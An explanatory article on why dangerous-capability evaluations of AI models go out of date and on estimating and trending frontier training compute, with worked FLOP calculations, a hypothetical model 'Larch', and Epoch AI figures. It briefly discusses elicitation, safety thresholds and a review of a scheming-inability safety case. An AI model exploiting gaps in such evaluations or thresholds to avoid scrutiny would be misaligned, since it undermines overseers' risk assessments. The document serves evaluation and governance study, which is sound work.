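# Growth of training compute in frontier AI models and how long an evaluation stays valid

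## Why an evaluation of an AI model goes out of date

Developers of large AI models test them before release to learn whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, make a biological weapon or cause other serious harm. Government institutes and independent groups run similar tests. Each test produces a finding about one model, in one set-up, on one date, but companies and regulators may rely on that finding for months while the field keeps changing. *Trends in AI*, a set of running measurements from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An evaluation's validity period is the time for which people can still rely on its conclusion. Estimating it takes some knowledge of how a model is made and what a test of it can establish.

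### Models, weights and computing power

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on billions of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs examples through it, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Pre-training, the first and most general stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and it does not change unless somebody trains it further.

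Running a trained model also takes computation, known as inference compute. If a user allows more of it, the model can write out longer chains of intermediate steps or attempt the same task fifty times, so the same weights may solve a problem they failed to solve with less. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

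Most serious applications also wrap the model in a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The developer Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hands out test tasks and grades the results. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through better prompts, tools, more inference compute or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Evaluators need it because finding dangerous capabilities means testing a model at the upper limit of its abilities, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

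Evaluators may also test a model while the public uses a product built with it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

### What a test can establish

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure of a capability evaluation. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activities, and try to get the model to complete them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or stops training until the risk is dealt with. If the model fails, the evaluators conclude that this model cannot yet carry out the dangerous activity.

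That conclusion depends on assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend. The list of harms must be complete, and the elicitation must have been good enough. Success at the proxy task must also be necessary for success at the real one. Otherwise, a model could fail the test and still reach the dangerous result another way.

A finding that a model cannot do a task goes out of date more easily than a finding that it can, because it relies on the elicitation assumption. When a model completes a task, its weights can do at least that much, and no later discovery will change that. A failure may reflect a real inability, but it may also result from a poor prompt or a missing tool. In a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can give lower bounds on capability but not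 upper bounds.

To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out what it can do, and don't need a true upper bound on its capabilities. Developers can give evaluators an advantage by letting them fine-tune the model or work with a version that has had no safety training. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers steal the weights, and it shrinks as attackers learn better methods. A finding that a model cannot yet do something therefore holds only for attackers up to a certain level of skill at a certain date.

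A risk assessment considers a model's circumstances as well as its test results. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and both depend on facts that no capability test measures: who has access to the model, which safeguards restrict its answers, and what a malicious person could obtain elsewhere. Some developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Access can matter more than the test result. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model they reach only through the developer's servers. Two models with identical test results can therefore deserve quite different risk assessments, and a model's risk assessment can change even when its test results do not.

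### Three ways the conclusion ages

An evaluation can go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same, because people may learn to use those weights better. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes current models as trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, and it is too generous in treating the evaluation as valid until the next update. Barnett and Thiergart cite tests of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a benchmark for exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the original tests, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. This was one old model on one narrow set of problems, so the size of the jump is a poor forecast for any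 other model.

*The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. In its example protocol, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed leaving a safety margin between the measured capability and the level at which the evaluation's conclusion would change, large enough to cover later improvements by the developer or by outsiders. Deployment can use up some of that margin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation.

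A company may also change which checkpoint runs under a product name such as ChatGPT. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that requests to its model Fable 5 could go to another model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered a safeguard. Researchers often fail to record which version they tested. In Iacono's audit of 40 empirical studies, only 7 gave a dated version or a comparably precise identifier. He chose and coded the studies alone and did not sample them at random, so the result can't be generalized to the whole field. Still, readers of the other 33 studies would struggle to tell whether today's product is the one tested.

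A model can change even between its evaluation and its release. Outside evaluators sometimes work in the last weeks before a launch, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the tested version is too different from the deployed one. The evaluation would then already be out of date at launch. Ordinary conversation does not change the weights of today's large commercial models. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is looking up stored text. Evaluations would be harder to keep current for models that update their weights while serving users, but the Oxford group wrote in January 2026 that frontier models (the largest or most capable of their time) were not yet doing this at scale.

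Finally, an evaluation can go out of date because other models become available. A competitor may release a stronger model, or someone may publish the weights of a model that matches last year's best closed system. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more powerful one, speeds this up, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can spread capabilities even from closed models. If a freely downloadable model is as useful to an attacker as the assessed model, the assessed model's marginal risk falls while the total risk in the world has probably risen, so the old assessment is wrong about both. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the general point that a claim made at release can become outdated even if the system never fails a release-time test.

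### Industry growth and the fixed model

Growth in the industry's training compute does not make a released model with fixed weights any stronger. Charts of AI progress join the scores of successive models, but readers can easily mistake the rising line for one model's improvement. For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 as new models have overtaken older ones.

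Growth in training compute affects a fixed model indirectly. It leads to successors, one of which may take over the product name. Inference also tends to get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a fixed budget can buy more attempts with the same weights if inference prices fall too. Engineers can use newer models to write better harnesses for older ones. Each strong release also changes the baseline for judging a model's marginal risk.

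A separate problem is whether a test of today's model can stand in for a test of the next one. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish the two cases because evaluators can work directly with an existing model but can only infer what a future one will do. Developers make that inference anyway. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds set below the level of real concern. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that if a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level. Fast growth in training compute can undermine this assumption by pushing a successor past the dangerous level before the next test. The reviewers add that developers want their products to have some of the capabilities in question, such as situational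 awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

### One model from March to September

Suppose a company finishes training a model called Larch, and evaluators test it on 1 March. They use 40 simulated network intrusions and decide in advance that 20 successes would mean Larch can carry out such attacks without expert help. With the best harness they have, Larch completes 8. They conclude that it cannot yet do so, with a safety margin of 12 tasks. They also note in their risk assessment that customers can reach Larch only through identified accounts, that a filter blocks most requests for attacks, and that no freely downloadable model does better.

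In June the company trains Larch further on programming problems and releases the new checkpoint under the same name. It keeps the March checkpoint available to business customers under a dated label. In July an unrelated group publishes a harness that lets models test their own attacks and retry. In August another developer releases an open-weight model that completes 22 of the 40 tasks with the July harness. On 1 September the evaluators test Larch with every combination of checkpoint and harness.

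| Larch checkpoint | March harness | July harness |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | 8 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| June weights | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The original conclusion still holds for the March weights, although the margin has fallen from 12 tasks to 5 without any change to the model. The conclusion is false for the product that most customers know as Larch, which crossed the threshold only because it combined the new checkpoint with the new harness. A company that tested the June weights with its old harness and the March weights with the new one would have passed both tests and missed the combined effect.

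The August release does not change any of the four numbers, but it undermines the risk assessment because identified accounts and a filter on Larch do little to stop an attacker who can download a model nearly as good and run it privately. At the fivefold yearly rate, the compute behind the largest training runs would have more than doubled between March and September, but that growth did not change the March weights. If the company now prepares Larch 2 with a much larger training run, the March score of 8 is a starting point for a forecast about that model but otherwise provides very little information about it.

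### The date on the assessment

Few published assessments carry an expiry date. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, recommend that outsiders obtain its period of validity and the justification for that period. They also wanted to know what observed behaviour would make the case invalid, and whether "model" meant the language model alone or included its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether the assessment of Larch covers the July harness. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) similarly recommends, on a smaller scale, that a compliance claim name the endpoint (the address at which the provider serves the model) and the test date, and that the deployer repeat the test on a schedule.

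A fixed schedule alone would have worked badly for Larch, because the model changed on particular days in June, July and August. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes the decay of evidence about AI systems as frequently discontinuous in this way. An assessment therefore needs both a date for repeating it and a list of trigger points, the events that bring that date forward. Developers have partly adopted this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that it may test more often if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too small, but finds no account of how large the buffer is or what determines the frequency of testing. In March, Larch's evaluators knew that their buffer was 12 tasks. To set a date, they also needed to know how fast better harnesses and further training would use it up, and to bring that date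 forward they needed a way to detect a new checkpoint released under an old name.

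## Estimating the compute of one training run

To forecast how soon a stronger successor will arrive, researchers need to know how much compute was used to train existing models. Some developers publish this figure or enough detail to calculate it, but many developers of closed models publish neither, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind a public database of AI models, describes three approaches: counting the arithmetic operations that training required, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and inferring compute from the finished model's benchmark scores. When a developer has not reported a figure, Epoch prefers to count operations, because the hardware calculation usually requires guessing how busy the chips were. It falls back on benchmark scores when details of both the model and the hardware are scarce.

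All three methods depend on a common unit, the FLOP. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition together, and some papers count the pair as one operation. Epoch counts it as two FLOP, so anyone who copies a figure from such a paper without converting it will halve the estimate. Epoch doesn't adjust for number format, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, although the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI training, can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

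### Counting operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer uses each of the model's parameters (its weights) in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass to work out how to adjust every weight, which costs about twice as much again. Together they come to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

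training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data three times, the tokens count three times.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. For these models the formula needs the active parameters, meaning those that a single token passes through. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba reports pre-training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives:

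6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure for the July 2025 version of the model. Using all 235 billion parameters in the formula would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eleven times too high. That mistake would also rank Qwen3 above Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has no experts and so uses all its parameters for every token. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama, about eight times the correct figure for Qwen3.

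The formula is an approximation and can be noticeably wrong for small models. For the original transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend, Epoch added up the arithmetic layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more, mainly because almost 30% of that model's parameters are in tables that convert words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables are a tiny share of the total. For very long inputs, the formula's estimate is too low because it ignores the arithmetic needed to compare tokens with one another.

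### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the chip's peak speed and utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50%.

Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² operations a second, and a utilization of 30%:

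2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI reported only the 2,500 V100-days. A utilization of 50% would raise the result to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The number format can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the training used 16-bit numbers throughout and 6.0 × 10²⁴ if it used 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴, between the two.

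Dividing a training budget by the rental price per chip-hour gives an estimate of the chip-hours used. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large this way. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was vaguer. Willison (2025) relayed on his blog a message from Anthropic that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments on cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even a vague statement from a developer can narrow the estimate to about a factor of ten.

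### Working back from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so researchers can estimate a model's compute from its scores. Epoch collects scores for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

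Epoch tested the procedure by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the others. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1-405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵, against a true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵, while the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true value. These tests used models whose developers disclose a lot about them, and the method may do worse on closed models, whose compute has to be estimated.

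Better training methods also make the curves outdated. If a new model gets more out of each operation than the models used to fit the curves, the procedure will overstate its compute. Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because Google had released it later than the other models. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores reflect both their training and the extra inference compute they use to work through a problem before answering. Most leading models now reason this way, so the method is of little use for the newest ones.

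Estimates from benchmarks are also useless for studying how benchmark scores depend on compute. Suppose the fitted curve associates a score of 70% with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company reaches 70% with half that amount thanks to a better training method. A researcher who doesn't know the true figure will read 4 × 10²⁵ off the curve. If that estimate is then used in a study of scores and compute, the model will fall exactly on the curve. The efficiency gain won't show up in the study, and the relationship will look tighter than it is. Epoch records the method behind each estimate in its database so that researchers can filter these entries out.

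### How far off an estimate may be

Epoch attaches one of three confidence labels to its entries, each standing for a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the intervals are:

| Label | Lower end (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
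| Confident | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch can rate an estimate Confident even if it had to guess the utilization, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range of 30 to 50%. It rates MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week, as Likely because the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Together, those choices could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch uses Speculative mostly for entries where it had to assume both the hardware and the training time.

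These bands are wide for anyone trying to date a trend, because at fivefold growth a year, a tenfold error equals about 17 months of growth. They are also wide for regulators who set a threshold in FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that were probably below that level but could not be confidently ruled out.

The labels are easy to misread because each one reflects the most uncertain of the recorded values for a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a well-documented compute figure can be labeled Speculative because Epoch AI had to guess the size of its dataset. In Epoch's table of capability scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is labeled Confident but has no compute figure.

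### GPT-4, Grok 4 and GPT-5

Epoch's estimates for some well-known models rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
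| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Company statements about chips, with an assumed scale-up |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Assumptions about pre-training and reinforcement learning |

OpenAI has never published the compute behind GPT-4. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days, and unconfirmed reports put the hardware at 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each A100 has a peak speed of 312 × 10¹² operations a second with 16-bit numbers. To reach Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days, 25,000 chips would have needed a utilization of 33%, and 20,000 would have needed 41%. Both are ordinary values, so the reports are at least consistent with one another. Other estimates depend on Epoch's figure. The start-up Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would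 be 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch raised that estimate to 10²⁵ because the company had reported that amount for an older and weaker model.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4. The estimate is based on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumed increase, and Epoch warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague". At 30 to 50% utilization, those hours amount to 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 5.3 to 8.8 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers. Epoch lists 5.0 × 10²⁶, which is a reasonable middle value because it falls in the small gap between the two ranges. It labels this figure Speculative, which allows for anything from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸.

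An earlier estimate of GPT-5's training compute by Epoch's researchers had a median of about 5 × 10²⁵. It assumed that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training, which makes the total 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training figure. The table's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ is also Speculative, and the difference between the two estimates is much smaller than the uncertainty, which is a factor of 31 in either direction.

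Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, although it performs better on many tasks. The table lists slightly less compute for GPT-4.5, but that figure comes from benchmark scores, and the hardware evidence gives a much higher one. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, that is 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the benchmark estimate. The hardware range is also partly guesswork, but it deserves more weight than the benchmark method, which is typically off by a factor of 2.2, and it supports the claim that GPT-5 used less compute.

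### What belongs to the run

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide which compute to count. Epoch AI's total for a model covers pre-training, including that of any existing model used as a component, and Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately. Leaving out post-training used to make little difference because, according to Epoch, most language models until recently took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. That changed around September 2024, when developers began to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

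The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and every token it writes takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. A count based only on the tokens used to adjust the weights would miss this. Chips also run less efficiently while a model is writing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about the actual figure. If a company used equal chip-hours for both stages, at 25% utilization for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would add only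 40% to the pre-training FLOP.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, makes it unclear how much compute to count. If a developer trains a large model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses its output to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the small model's compute could be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.5 × 10²⁵ if the large model's training is included. Epoch AI raises the question without settling it. The lower figure is right for a developer who already has the large model, and the higher one for a developer starting from nothing.

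The usual definition excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which account for most of the money. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough guess about one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they keep chips less busy than final runs do. Still, a figure for the final run greatly understates what it took to develop the model the first time. It is closer to what a competitor that already knew which methods work would need.

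Several releases may also share one pre-training run. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.8 from the same pre-training run as Opus 4.0, which was released a year earlier. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If it is true, adding up the compute of every Opus 4 release would count that run several times, and the only new compute for Opus 4.8 would be its later training.

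### Closed models released in 2026

Public estimates of training compute become scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's table of capability scores gives compute figures for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and both estimates are rated "Likely". It has none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as having the largest known training run.

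Lack of hardware does not explain why no larger run is known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s. Using all of it for one run, OpenAI could have matched Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in about six days. In practice, companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and they don't publish the split.

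The remaining estimates are informal guesses. One independent commentator guesses that pre-training a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos 5 takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. The commentator assumes 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. Such a cluster would draw about 300 megawatts. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's total capacity was roughly 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, based on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Anthropic could therefore have set aside enough chips, but no public source confirms that it did, or for how long. With half as many chips and 16-bit numbers, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the figure for Grok 4.

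## Measuring the growth of compute and data across frontier models

Researchers measure growth by plotting estimates for single training runs against the models' release dates. Published growth rates range from 1.35x to nearly 50x per year, mostly because researchers choose different models to measure.

### Fitting a straight line

Training compute has multiplied by a roughly constant factor each year, so researchers fit a straight line to its logarithm:

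log₁₀(compute) = a + b × release date in years

The slope b is the number of tenfold increases per year, so the yearly growth factor is 10ᵇ. For frontier language models, Epoch AI currently finds a slope of 0.7, or 5 times growth per year. The doubling time is 12 × log 2 ÷ log 5 = 5.2 months.

Four models are enough to show how the fit behaves:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
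| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 0.59, or growth of 3.9 times a year. Replacing Grok 4 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, lowers the growth rate to 2.9 times a year. Points at the ends of the period affect the slope most, and the last point, Grok 4, is the least certain. Moving it from the bottom to the top of its "Speculative" interval raises the growth rate from 2.4 to 6.3 times a year.

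A larger sample makes the fitted growth rate much more precise. Suppose a researcher has 40 models spread evenly over five years, and each compute estimate has a random error with a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3. If true growth is 5 times a year, those errors alone would usually leave the fitted rate between 4.4 and 5.6. Errors that go in the same direction for recent models are a bigger problem, because adding models does not cancel them. If the developers of the largest models stop publishing details, or if estimates leave out more and more reinforcement learning, the fitted rate will be too low however many models are included.

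Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to put an interval around a growth rate. It draws models at random from its list, allowing repeats, until it has a new list of the same length, and then fits the line again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of the slopes form the interval. The interval reflects the scatter among models, including random errors in the estimates, but it can't show that the largest models are missing from the list.

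### Which models to include

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends to several groups of models from one database, which held 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. A model counts as notable in this database if it has a highly cited paper, a record on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or significant use. Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

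| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) |
| Frontier models | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) |

The rate for language models was 9.5 mostly because they were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. They started well below those systems, drew level around the time of GPT-3, and then grew about as fast as everything else at the frontier. Extending the rate of 9.5 from GPT-3 to July 2025 predicts a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 60 times the estimate for Grok 4. A rate of 4.2 predicts 4.6 × 10²⁶, very close to the estimate, and a rate of 5 predicts 1.1 × 10²⁷. Grok 4 came out a year after the analysis,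 so this is a fair test of the slower rates, but a weak one because the estimate for Grok 4 is so uncertain.

Epoch AI found that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5.2 to 5.4 a year since 2010, whether the frontier is defined as the top 5 models, the top 20, or any number in between. Its older definition, which picked models well above the average of their time, would have given a factor of 3.7 on the same data.

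The growth estimate depends more on whether the sample includes two unusual systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, than on the cut-off. DeepMind built both to play the board game Go, and most of their training compute went to simulating games. They used far more compute than other models of their time, so including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. It lowers the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the largest training runs ended with AlphaGo Zero and reported that compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is growth of more than 11 times a year.

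The 2022 paper by Epoch's researchers had only 98 compute estimates. It found that training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and Epoch AI reports the same rate today from its much larger database. For the largest models between 2016 and 2022, however, the paper found growth of only 2.3 times a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-3 would have put the largest model of March 2023 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. The trend for notable models predicted the next large model better, because the trend for the largest models started near the AlphaGo outliers.

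Growth estimates from hand-picked samples also depend on which models are included. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) fitted a line through twelve well-known models from 2012 to 2026 and found growth of 3.5 times a year. Sharma warns that dropping the language model BERT-Large, which used unusually little compute, would raise the slope. The first and last points alone imply growth of about 4.8 times a year. The last point is an assumed figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for runs in 2026, which is lower than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier.

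### Medians over a changing list

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, needed a growth rate for a model of competition between nations. They took every notable model in Epoch's database with a compute estimate and compared the median for each year with the next. Their yearly figures show how much the choice of statistic matters:

| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Mean (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) |
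|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 48 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 37 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The median rose 48-fold in one year and 1.35-fold in the next. Over the same two years, the mean rose 3-fold and then 6.5-fold, while the largest value fell by a quarter and then rose 13-fold.

Clancy and Naugle attributed the 48-fold jump to the arrival and rapid evolution of large language models, and used 1.35 as their rate for later years. Much of the jump more likely came from a change in which models were on the list. The smallest model in the 2023 sample used 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the smallest in 2024 used about 12,000 times as much. A small research model can qualify as notable if its paper collects more than 1,000 citations, which takes time, so recent years contain fewer such models. With fewer small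 models in the sample, the median rises even if nobody trains anything larger.

They call their findings extremely preliminary and accept that the values may be too low. Still, at growth of 1.35 times a year, a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would come almost eight years after Grok 4's release, compared with 17 months at 5 times a year. The median of all notable models is the wrong statistic for estimating when a frontier model's successor will arrive, because the typical notable model is nowhere near the frontier.

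### Fivefold growth since 2020

The current estimate avoids most of these problems by following only the largest language models since 2020, by which time they had caught up with the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That interval corresponds to compute doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Over two years, it widens to between 16 and 36 times.

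The estimate is less informative about 2026 than the date of its latest update might suggest. In November 2026 Epoch AI put total growth among the top five models since 2020 at about 10,000 times. At 5 times a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to about September 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Extending the trend from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the informal guess for a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about a third of that. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the frontier has fallen behind the trend or whether the training runs that match it are secret.

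Comparing individual models can make growth look much slower. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, estimated compute rose about 24 times in 2.3 years, or 4 times a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it rose only about 3 times in 2.4 years, or 1.6 times a year. The earlier median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 gives a rate of about 1.4 times a year. The first comparison is better for estimating how large a run any developer might attempt. The second describes what OpenAI's customers received, and it isn't a sign of slow progress, because GPT-5 outperformed models that had probably used more compute.

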